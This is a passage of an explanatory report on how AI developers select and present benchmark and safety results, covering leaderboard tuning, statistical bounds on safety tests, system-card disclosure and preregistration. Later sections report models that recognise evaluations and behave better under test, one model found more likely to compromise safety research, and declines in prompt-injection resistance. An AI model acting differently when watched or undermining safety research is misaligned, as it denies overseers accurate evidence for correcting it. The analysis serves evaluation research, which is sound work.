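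Meta had partly disclosed the customization. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, the company labelled the model as optimized for conversation, and the site's rules did not expressly forbid customized versions. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later said in a podcast that tuning a version for the top of the leaderboard had been "relatively easy" and that the released model had no such tuning (quoted in Willison, 2025).

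As he was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun told the *Financial Times* that the results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks (The Decoder, *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*). This is one participant's account, and it doesn't include the number of benchmarks affected.

A long table of benchmark scores can be more misleading than a short one if the developer uses a different version of the model for each benchmark. Suppose that one version scores 80 on coding and 60 on conversation, and another scores 60 on coding and 80 on conversation. A table that takes the better score on each benchmark shows 80 on both, although neither version achieves that. With ten benchmarks, the developer could report excellent scores from ten specialized versions, and each score would be accurate even if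 no single version achieved them all. Readers can rely on such a table only if every score comes from the model they will be able to use.

### How the leaderboard's rules have changed

A month after the criticism, LMArena (2025) stated explicitly that every developer could test several versions in private. If a developer tested more than ten at once, the site would mark the released version's score "provisional" until it received 2,000 new votes. The site also promised to publish a list of retired models and all the votes behind the leaderboard. In September, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025), it began to add the label "preliminary" to the score of any model that developers had first tested anonymously, however many versions they had tried.

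These labels reduce the effect of luck, though perhaps not completely. The best of 50 identical versions gains 14 points by chance from its original 3,000 votes. If the site pools old and new votes, about 9 of those points would remain after 2,000 new votes. More votes would reduce this further.

The April 30, 2026 version of Arena's rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, also addresses the switch that Meta made. A developer that gives the public early access to a model through the site must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the released version.

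Singh and colleagues had asked the site to publish every private score permanently and to set a public limit, such as three versions at a time. The 2026 rules include neither measure. The site still reports the scores of unreleased models only to their developers, who may also withdraw a model before the test is finished. But the site's operators know how many versions each developer tried. If they published that number next to the score, readers could at least estimate how much luck had contributed.

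### Are the published scores accurate?

Developers can select favourable results without falsifying any of them. Epoch AI found close agreement between published GPQA Diamond scores and its own, based on one leading model from each of eight developers.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Epoch AI's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 |
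| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 |
| Mistral Large (July 2024) | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, but the standard errors are so large that the test for a single model would miss an exaggeration smaller than roughly four to six points. Averaging across models gives a more precise estimate. Mistral had not published a GPQA score, so Epoch AI used one from an outside evaluator that Mistral had endorsed. For the other seven models, the developers' scores were higher by an average of 1.1 points. If the errors are independent, the 95% interval runs from about −1 to 3 points, so a small exaggeration is possible but a large one is unlikely.

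Llama 4 Maverick is an example of selective reporting with accurate scores. Its published GPQA score agrees with Epoch AI's within the margin of error, but a different version of the model earned its Chatbot Arena ranking. Checking the published scores would not have revealed this, because the Chatbot Arena score was correct for the version tested there.

GPQA has few settings and was the most popular benchmark among Western developers in 2025, so outsiders often rerun it and would notice if a developer left it out. Exaggerated scores would be harder to detect on the 146 benchmarks that only one developer used. The evidence therefore suggests that selective reporting is a greater risk than false numbers, but it doesn't rule out false numbers on less familiar tests.

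### Differences without margins of error

Published scores can be accurate but still give little evidence of which model is better if nobody reports their uncertainty. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The Oxford Internet Institute, which led the review, warns in its summary, *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025), that some reported differences between models may be due to chance.

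The reviewers had to interpret what each paper did. When a second reviewer checked 46 of the papers, average agreement across all the questions was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The 16% figure is therefore somewhat uncertain, but the true share is unlikely to be a majority.

The figure covers researchers who publish benchmarks, many of whom have no model to sell, so it does not show how often developers report uncertainty in their announcements. But leaving out margins of error is common in research papers, so readers may not notice when developers do it.

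### Shared records of evaluations

A shared public record could make gaps in reporting easier to see. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) introduces one that covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and more than 100,000 results. Software collects scores from leaderboards, testing tools and contributors, then matches different names for the same model or benchmark. Each score also gets a precise description. For example, a GPT-5 score of 0.994 on "MATH" is listed as accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, as reported by Artificial Analysis.

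The record then shows which details are missing. For ordinary benchmarks, these can include the temperature and the maximum answer length, which someone would need to repeat the test. For agentic benchmarks, they can also include the scaffold and the limits on the agent. At least one of these details was missing for 96.5% of the entries, and the temperature was missing for 93.9%. Reuel and colleagues also compared 180 model-benchmark combinations for which both the developer and an outside tester had reported results. The outside testers supplied 16.6% of the basic details on average, and the developers supplied none.

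Some of these gaps may come from the collection process. If a developer gave the temperature in a footnote and the software copied only the score, the record would show the temperature as missing. The figures therefore measure what a reader can find in the shared record, which may be less than the developers disclosed. Reuel and colleagues deliberately do not grade completeness, so the only penalty a developer faces in the record is the visible gap.

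Independent checks were rare, with only one party reporting a result for 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark. Of 181 groups of results where different organizations had used the same metric on the same model, 94 (52%) contained scores that differed by more than 5%. In the broader set of all combinations with more than one reporter, only 7.2% had such differences.

The 52% does not necessarily contradict the close agreement that Epoch AI found, because the record mixes results from different prompts, scaffolds and other settings, and its threshold does not account for chance. If two evaluators ran exactly the same test and their scores each had a standard error of 2.5 points, the scores would differ by more than 5 points about 16% of the time. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain half of the groups, but differences in settings could explain much of the rest, even if no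 one reported a false score.

The record cannot show which tests developers ran without publishing the results. It has scores for about 50,000 of the 3.7 million possible model-benchmark pairs, or 1.4%. Most of the missing scores are probably harmless, because nobody needs to test every old or specialized model on every benchmark. For the rest, the developer may have never run the test, withheld the result, or published it somewhere the software did not search.

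A record could reveal withheld results only if it included the tests developers started as well as the results they published. *Evaluation Cards* has a field for linking to a plan registered before the evaluation, which could provide part of this information, but the field was empty for all 635 benchmarks.

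## Do longer safety reports and model cards give better protection?

When developers announce what a model can do, the main risk for readers is that the reported successes came from luck or selection. A safety report usually claims that testers looked for a serious problem and found none, so the more serious mistake is missing a hazard. Methods that prevent exaggerated claims of success can make that mistake more likely.

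Suppose an old model gives harmful answers to 0.5% of a certain kind of request, and its successor to 1%. A developer tests both on 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a popular benchmark of harmful requests. Simulations in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) imply that a test at the 5% level would detect this difference only about 23% of the time. If the developer tests for twenty hazards and applies a Bonferroni correction, the chance falls to about 3%. The correction prevents false alarms, but a false alarm may mean only a few more days of testing, whereas missing a real increase can lead the developer to release a dangerous model.

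### What a clean result rules out

Many safety tests find no failures at all. If a model fails on a share p of prompts, independently each time, it passes all n prompts with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 520 prompts, the bound is 0.57%, or one failure in 174. Dividing 3 by n gives almost the same answer. Passing every prompt is strong evidence against a failure rate of 1%, because a model with that rate would fail at least once 99.5% of the time. It is weak evidence against a rate of one in 1,000, because a model with that rate would pass all 520 prompts 59.4% of the time. At that rate, the model would give about 1,000 harmful answers to a million such requests.

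A longer report can cover more hazards, but the evidence for each one gets weaker if the developer divides the same number of prompts among them.

| Prompts, all passed | Upper bound on the failure rate for each hazard |
|---|---|
| 520 on one hazard | 0.57% |
| 26 on each of 20 hazards | 10.9% |
| 520 on each of 20 hazards | 0.57% |
| 520 on each of 20 hazards, with 95% confidence that all 20 bounds hold | 1.15% |

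The last row includes a Bonferroni correction, which here makes the developer's claim of safety more cautious.

Rare failures take far more prompts to detect than common ones. To keep the chance of missing a failure below 5%, testers need 299 prompts if the model fails on 1% of them, 2,995 if it fails on 0.1% and about 300,000 if it fails on 0.001%. Seven of the eight benchmarks that Kaur examined have enough prompts for the 1% rate, but even the largest, with 2,100, has too few for the 0.1% rate. They can rule out common failures but not rare ones, and a single rare failure might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

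Even these figures hold only if the prompts are independent, but benchmark designers often write many prompts from one template. The correction has the same form as the one for correlated metrics. If prompts come in groups of ten and results within a group have a correlation of 0.1, then 520 prompts give roughly as much information as 274 independent ones.

The bound also applies only to requests like those in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, another benchmark of harmful requests, with 9,089 real user queries. Prompts within the benchmarks were about three times as similar to one another as to the real queries, and the two benchmarks partly overlapped. But the queries came from ordinary use, so this comparison does not show how well the benchmarks represent real attacks.

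One well-designed test can provide as much evidence as thousands of benchmark prompts. Kaur imagines a team of experts whose attack would succeed 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. If the attack fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. A benchmark that has to distinguish a failure rate of one in 1,000 from one in 2,000 would need about 4,400 prompts in a row without a failure to lower the odds as much. But if the attack would succeed 85% of the time against an acceptable model, its failure lowers the odds by a factor of only 1.5. Testers can estimate the success rate against a dangerous model by attacking a model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the result.

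### The same model in a different set-up

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested whether safety scores still hold when a developer builds a model into a larger system. The study tested Mistral Large 2, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 on four benchmarks. Three of them test for social bias (BBQ), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and sycophancy. The other combines XSTest and OR-Bench to check that models refuse dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones.

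Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds. The ReAct scaffold let it reason in steps and use simple tools. The multi-agent scaffold added a second copy of the model to criticize the first answer. The map-reduce scaffold split the question into parts, gave each part to a separate copy of the model and combined the answers. Gringras had 60,112 scored evaluations after exclusions.

| Set-up | Safe answers, all four benchmarks | Correct answers, TruthfulQA |
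|---|---|---|
| Direct | 75.9% | 83.5% |
| ReAct | 75.1% | 84.4% |
| Multi-agent | 75.0% | 87.6% |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | 64.2% |

The drop under map-reduce may not mean that the models became less safe, because when the scaffold split up a multiple-choice question, most of the model copies working on the parts never saw the answer options. Gringras restored the options for 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA. Four of the five models tested this way regained 40% to 91% of what they had lost, while Llama 4 regained nothing.

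The averages also hid large changes in opposite directions. On the sycophancy benchmark, map-reduce changed the overall score by only 0.4 percentage points, but Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points lower and Llama 4 scored 18.8 points higher. With the multi-agent scaffold, models did slightly better on BBQ questions that the passage didn't answer, where the correct response is to say so, but their accuracy on questions it did answer fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. This may be because a critic looking for bias encourages the model to say it cannot tell.

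In a separate experiment, Gringras asked five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form and collected 4,400 answers. The last two rows of the table show comparison tests with no safety content.

| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
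| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Changing the format moved measured safety by about 5 to 20 points. Part of the difference may come from the AI judge that graded the open-ended answers, since software scored the multiple-choice ones. But a developer choosing a format would face the same difference, whatever its cause. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 beat Opus 4.6 by 57.1% to 42.1% with multiple choice but lost by 75.0% to 60.0% with open-ended questions. Either developer could therefore accurately report that its model was less sycophantic than the other.

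Scoring errors can be just as large. In a side test of commercial scaffolds, Gringras's software sometimes mistook the pronoun "I" for an answer letter, which inflated the gap between two scaffolds from 15 points to 48. A specification curve had not revealed the error, and Gringras found it by reading the raw answers.

Opus 4.6 was also the main model Gringras used to build the study's software, which could have favoured the model in ways that are hard to detect. Without its results, the overall drop under map-reduce was 5.6 points instead of 7.3, so the main finding does not depend on Opus 4.6.

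### How reliable is one overall safety score?

A long report often ends in a short verdict, so it matters whether the separate results add up to a dependable overall score. Gringras estimated this with a reliability coefficient from educational testing:

reliability = V/(V + E)

V is the variance of the models' true average safety, and E is the variance of the error from using these particular benchmarks and scaffolds. The estimate of V / (V + E) was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. It implies a standard deviation of about 2.6 points for the models' true averages and about 4.5 points for the error.

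If both are normally distributed, the coefficient determines how often the overall score would put two randomly chosen models in the right order:

| Reliability | Pairs of models in the right order |
|---|---|
| 0 (bottom of the interval) | 50% |
| 0.251 (estimate) | 67% |
| 0.879 (top of the interval) | 89% |

The interval is wide mainly because the calculation used only five models (Gemini had no usable sycophancy results). Three other versions of the calculation gave estimates of 0, 0.37 and 0.58, and all their intervals included zero. The data therefore give no good reason to trust the overall score as a measure of which model is safer. They do not show that the score is worthless, since a reliability of 0.879 would be very good. They also do not show that the separate benchmark results are unreliable, or that tests for scheming or weapons knowledge have the same problem.

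Gringras sensibly concludes that developers should not decide whether to release a model based only on a single overall score, but the reliability coefficient only partly supports this. The coefficient measures how well the score separates models from one another, so it would be zero for five equally safe models even if every score were exact. A developer that requires a minimum level of safety needs to know how precisely the score measures that level.

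More tests would probably help. Gringras estimates that 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds would raise reliability to 0.51, enough to order about 75% of pairs correctly. This would require six times as many benchmark-scaffold combinations as the study used, and the estimate assumes the new benchmarks resemble the old ones. A reliable score can still be misleading if it consistently measures something other than safety.

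### Safety benchmarks that measure general ability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, found that many safety benchmarks mostly measured how capable a model was. They tested 26 chat models on 12 ability benchmarks, such as MMLU and GSM8K, and used principal component analysis to combine the results into one ability score, which captured 71% of the variance. They then calculated the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark, with all safety benchmarks scored so that higher meant safer.

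| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| BBQ, answer in the passage | Social bias | 0.77 |
| Discrim-Eval | Discrimination in decisions | 0.33 |
| BBQ, ambiguous passage | Social bias | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful conduct in text-based games | −0.50 |
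| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 |

A developer could expect a larger model to do better on the first four benchmarks without any work on safety. Reporting all four would make the progress look broad, although much of it would be a single improvement counted four times. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting gains in ability as gains in safety. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post about the study, reports a high correlation for around half of the benchmarks.

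The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of benchmark. Ren and colleagues measured how well the models' confidence matched their accuracy on MMLU. Of two common formulas, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, and the root-mean-square calibration error only 0.20. A developer whose new model was more accurate but no better at judging its own confidence could therefore report an improvement by choosing the Brier score.

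A benchmark that correlates highly with general ability can still be useful. A model that repeats fewer medical myths is safer for its users, whatever caused the improvement. The correlations come from models released in 2024 or earlier, and they could be weaker among today's leading models, which differ less in general ability. The negative correlations matter at least as much for safety reports. Among those models, the more capable ones were more sycophantic, and an average over all eight rows of the table could have hidden this.

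A long list of safety benchmarks can also be narrow if most of them test only for known risks. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, though it didn't test their correlation with ability. It classified 170 (81%) as testing only for known risks with predetermined triggers, such as a fixed list of jailbreaks. Only two tested for entirely unforeseen behaviour. A developer could run all 170 and still miss a hazard that none of their designers had thought of.

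Yu and colleagues also found that 166 of the benchmarks relied mainly or entirely on the share of tests passed, and only 36 distinguished harms by severity. Pass rates alone are a poor guide to how often users will encounter a failure. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the share of requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real use. By this formula, the model would fail on self-harm in about one query in 91,000 and on sexual content in about one in 110. They print a lower frequency for sexual content, which does not match their formula. The rarer failure may still be the worse one, so a report would need to give both frequency and severity.

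### What the documents disclose

System cards can now exceed 200 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of one of them. Several groups have checked such documents, and their results suggest that developers describe what they tested more fully than how they tested it.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) checked the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, a checklist for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks. Sixteen of the 23 criteria were fully or partly met by at least one report, and the other seven were met by none. All three reports lacked sample questions, full details of how testers had tried to bring out the model's abilities, and a concrete account of what results would have changed the developer's conclusion.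 Without that account, readers cannot tell whether any score would have counted as dangerous.

The o3 report shows how a fully disclosed score can mislead. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test of practical virology, which suggested no increase in risk. It also disclosed that each question had one correct option. SecureBio, which created the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model has to find every correct option. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format may have hidden this improvement, and OpenAI did not warn readers of that possibility in the report.

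The Gemini report gave confidence intervals for the virology test, which the other two reports did not, but it left out human experts' scores. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The experts had taken a harder version of the virology test, so that comparison overstates the model's relative performance. Even so, readers could have learned much more about the risk from a few extra numbers. The Claude 4 report included a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons, but outsiders could not tell whether the questions required planning or only recalling facts.

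These were among the most detailed reports available at the time, and all three appeared before the checklist. Reed and colleagues also had to use their own judgement in applying it. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in a wider sample. It scored 20 evaluation reports from developers and outside testers, giving 0 for no information on a topic, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a full account. The average was 1.25 for what the testers evaluated, 0.35 for what access and resources they had, and 0.15 for who had chosen and paid them. The scores measure how much the reports disclosed, not how good the tests were.

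Missing details can make an exact result hard to interpret. In the Claude 2 model card, Anthropic reported harmful answers to four of 328 prompts. According to Kaur, the testers had sampled five answers to each prompt, or 1,640 answers, and the card did not say how many of those were harmful. If each of the four prompts produced one to five harmful answers, the rate per answer was between 0.2% and 1.2%. In nine documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with exact numbers of both failures and trials.

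More recent cards disclose serious problems, but not always prominently. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, compared that June 2026 card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Simula did not test the models itself. It found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, because these required Anthropic's internal tools, large computing budgets or settings not available to customers. The other developers' cards had similar limits, but gave less information about test questions that had leaked into the training data.

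The same card reported a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research. This increase is hard to judge without the underlying rates, since a rise from 0.1% to 0.7% would be much less serious than a rise from 10% to 70%. Simula also lists declines in blocking prompt injection, where hidden instructions hijack a model, and in handling the risk of self-harm. It says the card disclosed these problems quietly under a reassuring headline, and that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 reports comparable declines.

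The card's summary gives a more favourable picture of prompt injection, with Anthropic saying that Mythos 5 achieved the best result yet seen on an outside company's benchmark. Both this and Simula's account can be correct, because a model can improve on one test and get worse on another. But someone who reads only the summary would learn only about the improvement. A 200-page card protects readers from selective reporting only if somebody reads all of it, and whoever writes the summary can still choose from many results.

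Long reports are also hard to compare when developers use different tests. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of its annual AI Index, finds that almost all leading developers publish results on ability benchmarks, but reporting on benchmarks for safety, fairness and similar qualities remains sparse. According to AI News, most entries in the chapter's table of these benchmarks are empty, and only Claude Opus 4.5 has results on more than two of the benchmarks. A developer can therefore publish a long safety report that omits almost every shared benchmark. The developer's own tests may suit its model better, but outsiders cannot use them to compare the model with a rival.

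A developer can also share a lot of information without assessing risk well. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies. Anthropic received a B+ for sharing information but only a C+ for assessing risks, and no company scored higher than C+ for assessing risks. The institute campaigns on AI risk and the grades are judgements, but the panel did distinguish openness from good testing.

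### When a model suspects a test

A model may behave better when it suspects it is being tested, which could distort all the behavioural tests in a report in the same way. Suppose a report contains 20 tests, each with a 30% chance of exposing a dangerous tendency if the model behaves as it would in real use. If the model recognizes a test, it behaves well and the test finds nothing.

| How the model recognizes tests | Chance that all 20 tests miss the danger |
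|---|---|
| It never does | 0.08% |
| 40% chance, separately for each test | 1.9% |
| 40% chance of recognizing all of them together | 40% |

In the last case, adding more tests of the same kind hardly helps. Kaur uses information theory to argue that if a model adopts a single strategy once it infers that it is being tested, all the results depend on that strategy, and no combination of them can reveal more about the model's safety than the strategy does. Testing the procedure on a model known to be dangerous may not solve this, because that model might not recognize the test.

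Models already suspect testing often enough for developers to report it. In the June 2026 card, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 showed awareness of evaluation or reasoned about being graded at significant rates, as the earlier Opus 4.8 had.

This suspicion may have made several of Mythos 5's safety results too favourable at once, but that is only an inference, since a model can suspect it is being tested and still behave as it otherwise would. Testers can compare the model's behaviour with and without signs of suspicion, but the comparison cannot account for suspicion the model does not express. Still, the possibility is a reason not to count twenty good behavioural results as twenty independent pieces of evidence.

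Other kinds of evidence may not share this error. Anthropic also examined the internal workings of Mythos 5 and says they indicate that the model knows some of its reckless actions are transgressive while it takes them. Unplanned observations can help too. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. Those evaluations mainly measure hacking skill, so the evidence about alignment came from how models behaved during the tests as well as from their scores.

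## Does choosing the metrics in advance prevent selective reporting?

Someone summarizing a 200-page system card can choose from hundreds of results. Preregistration removes most of that freedom by making researchers publish a dated record of their hypotheses, metrics and planned analysis before they know the results. Medical researchers have had to register many clinical trials for years, and psychologists and economists later adopted the practice, so there is some evidence of how well it works.

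### What a plan fixes

Suppose a developer wants to show that its new model gives less harmful advice than the old one. In a useful plan, the developer would name one primary metric, such as the share of answers that a particular AI judge rates as harmful across 2,000 specified requests. It would also set a threshold for claiming an improvement, for example that the share must fall by at least one percentage point and the difference must be statistically significant. Finally, it would specify the prompt, the settings, the statistical test and how to treat answers that break off halfway. Each of these decisions removes some of the choices that the developer could otherwise make after seeing the scores.

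Once the plan names a primary metric, the developer can safely measure any number of others. If the model has not improved, the primary test gives a false positive 5% of the time, however many other metrics the developer measures. Advertising the best of twenty independent metrics would raise that rate to 64%. The other results can still go in the report as leads or warnings, but they cannot support the main claim. A developer that wants to rely on several metrics can register them all and correct for their number. Readers can check the correction because they know how many tests there were.

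The drawback of choosing the primary metric in advance is that the developer can't claim success from an improvement that metric doesn't measure. If the new model gives much safer medical advice but the primary metric covers cybersecurity, the developer has to run another study first.

### Heart trials before and after registration

ClinicalTrials.gov, a public US register of medical trials, opened in 2000. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared trials from before and after that year. It covered 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute.

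| | Before 2000 | 2000 and later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Article named a primary outcome | 23 | 25 |
| Benefit on the primary outcome | 17 | 2 |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Harm | 1 | 1 |

The share of trials that found a benefit fell from 57% to 8%. However, 12 of the 25 registered trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular outcome. If the researchers had been free to call that outcome the primary one, about half of the registered trials could have reported success, which is close to the earlier 57%.

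Some of those 12 benefits may be real. If every treatment were useless and every trial measured 12 independent outcomes, only about 26% of trials would show a benefit on at least one outcome by luck, but 48% of these trials did. The percentage expected by luck would be higher if the trials measured more outcomes. Registration cannot show which benefits were real, but it stopped the researchers from presenting them as the effects the trials were designed to test.

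Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the fall. All the unregistered trials came before 2000 and all the registered ones after, so anything else that changed around then could be responsible. They found that trials used a placebo about equally often in both periods, so a switch to stronger comparison treatments does not explain the difference. But ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which left less for a new treatment to add, and the institute had become more directly involved in running the trials.

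The figures for deaths are another reason for caution. Five of the earlier trials found a reduction in total deaths, compared with at most one of the later ones. Researchers have little freedom in how they count deaths, so registration should have had little effect on this result. The difference is not statistically significant, but if it is real, something besides registration also changed between the earlier and later trials.

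Direct comparisons of registered and unregistered trials give mixed results. *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' (ICMJE) prospective registration* found favourable results in 31 of 35 unregistered trials (89%) and 251 of 390 registered ones (64%). *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials*, which examined new cancer drugs, found that registered trials favoured the drug as often as unregistered ones. It suggests, as one possible explanation, that companies registered their most promising trials early, which could hide a real effect of registration.

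### Outcome switching

Researchers can register an outcome and then not report it. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They compared each article with the outcomes specified before the trial began, and found discrepancies in 58. The trial researchers had correctly reported 76% of their primary outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones. They had also added 365 outcomes, more than five per trial, without telling readers they were new.

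Goldacre and colleagues accepted any change that an article declared, so all of these were undisclosed. But a minor omission was enough to put a trial among the 58, so the figure does not mean that 87% of the trials reached the wrong conclusion. An earlier review they cite found that switching favoured statistically significant outcomes in about half of the trials where researchers had checked for this.

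All five journals had endorsed reporting rules that require authors to declare such changes. Goldacre and colleagues sent a correction letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. *The New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received. Checking a single trial took between one and seven hours. Registration therefore makes switching detectable, but someone still has to compare the plan with the report, and a journal or regulator has to act on the result.

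### Registration with and without a detailed plan

Registrations also differ in how much they commit researchers to. In *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) examined almost 16,000 test results from 314 articles about randomized trials in leading economics journals. Of these studies, 83 were registered, 44 with a detailed analysis plan and 39 with only the registry's short form.

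Brodeur and colleagues looked for signs of p-hacking (trying different analyses until one is significant). They compared the number of results that barely reached the 5% significance threshold with the number that barely missed it. Without manipulation, the two should be about equal, so a surplus of barely significant results suggests that researchers or journals favoured them.

Registration by itself made no detectable difference. Among registered studies, the share of borderline results that were significant was about ten percentage points lower when there was a detailed plan. A second method estimated how much more likely a significant result was to be published than a non-significant one:

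| Type of study | Advantage of a significant result |
|---|---|
| Not registered | 1.67 times as likely |
| Registered without a detailed plan | 2.09 times as likely |
| Registered with a detailed plan | 1.38 times as likely |

This is encouraging but weak evidence for detailed plans. The ten-point difference disappeared at the 10% significance threshold, and studies with plans had no significant advantage over unregistered studies in the borderline test. Brodeur and colleagues also counted a study as registered if its researchers had registered it at any time before the trial ended, and only 29 of the 83 were registered before the trial began. They point out that they did not preregister their own analysis of detailed plans and that readers should treat it as exploratory.

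Many registrations were vague. Some listed "health outcomes" instead of a specific measure such as the incidence of cardiac arrest. About a third of the estimates in registered articles concerned outcomes that the registration had not mentioned. An AI developer that registered a test of "coding ability" could likewise still choose the benchmark, the scaffold and the scoring method. Brodeur and colleagues found no clear link between vagueness and p-hacking, but 83 articles may be too few to reveal one.

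Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2024), in *Preregistration in practice*, found no robust evidence that preregistration prevents p-hacking in psychology, even though psychologists usually include an analysis plan when they preregister. Preregistration did seem to improve statistical power. Brodeur and colleagues mention better results for registered reports, in which a journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish before the study begins. In psychology, registered reports contain more results that fail to support the hypothesis. This makes sense, since a disappointing result no longer prevents publication.

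### The dispute over preregistration

Nosek, Beck and colleagues (2019), in *Preregistration Is Hard, And Worthwhile*, defend preregistration because it reduces flexibility that researchers use without noticing. Readers can then tell planned tests from unplanned ones and better judge how uncertain a finding is. Nosek and colleagues concede that researchers need practice to make decisions before analysing the data, and judgement to write a report that respects both the plan and what happened.

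In *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, Szollosi and colleagues (2020) reject the arguments that preregistration solves statistical problems such as the family-wise error rate and that it nudges researchers to think harder about their theories and methods. They argue that what a test can reveal depends entirely on how well its statistical model matches the theory behind it. Suppose a psychologist preregisters the prediction that confident people will press a button faster, follows the plan exactly, and turns out to be right. The result still explains little about confidence or reaction time if no good theory connects them.

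A plan can also be statistically wrong. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* points out that following a faulty plan can produce an invalid p-value, while a researcher who notices the fault and departs from the plan may get a valid one. Departures can also make the analysis worse if researchers base them on the data without accounting for this. The article concludes that preregistration neither guarantees statistical rigour nor is necessary for it.

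Defenders of preregistration are unconvinced by its critics. Lakens (2025), in a set of lecture slides, quotes another psychologist's view that most criticism of preregistration is "half-baked" and raises points that defenders have already answered. Lakens also quotes Szollosi and colleagues' claim that statistical problems become irrelevant when theories determine which comparisons to make. That claim is hard to apply to AI, because no theory determined which of 231 benchmarks developers should announce in 2025. But the critics are right that a plan cannot make a poor metric meaningful, and calling most criticism "half-baked" does not refute that point.

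The claim that planning improves research has some support. *A survey on how preregistration affects the research workflow* (Sarafoglou, Kovacs and colleagues, 2022) covered 355 researchers, 299 of whom had preregistered studies, and most believed that preregistration improves the quality of their projects. People who choose to preregister probably expect it to help, so the greater statistical power that van den Akker and colleagues found is better evidence.

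Some critics object only to making preregistration mandatory. *How to Produce, Identify, and Motivate Robust Psychological Science*, for example, praises it as a tool. Brodeur and colleagues have a related worry, which they describe as a variant of Goodhart's law. Detailed plans may be associated with more credible results today partly because careful researchers choose to write them, and that association could weaken if everyone had to write them.

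### When anyone can run the test first

Medical researchers register a new trial before the patients have taken the drug, so there are no results to see yet. But an AI developer can run a public benchmark, look at the score, and then register a plan to run it again. The date on the plan is therefore very little evidence that the developer chose the metrics before seeing the scores.

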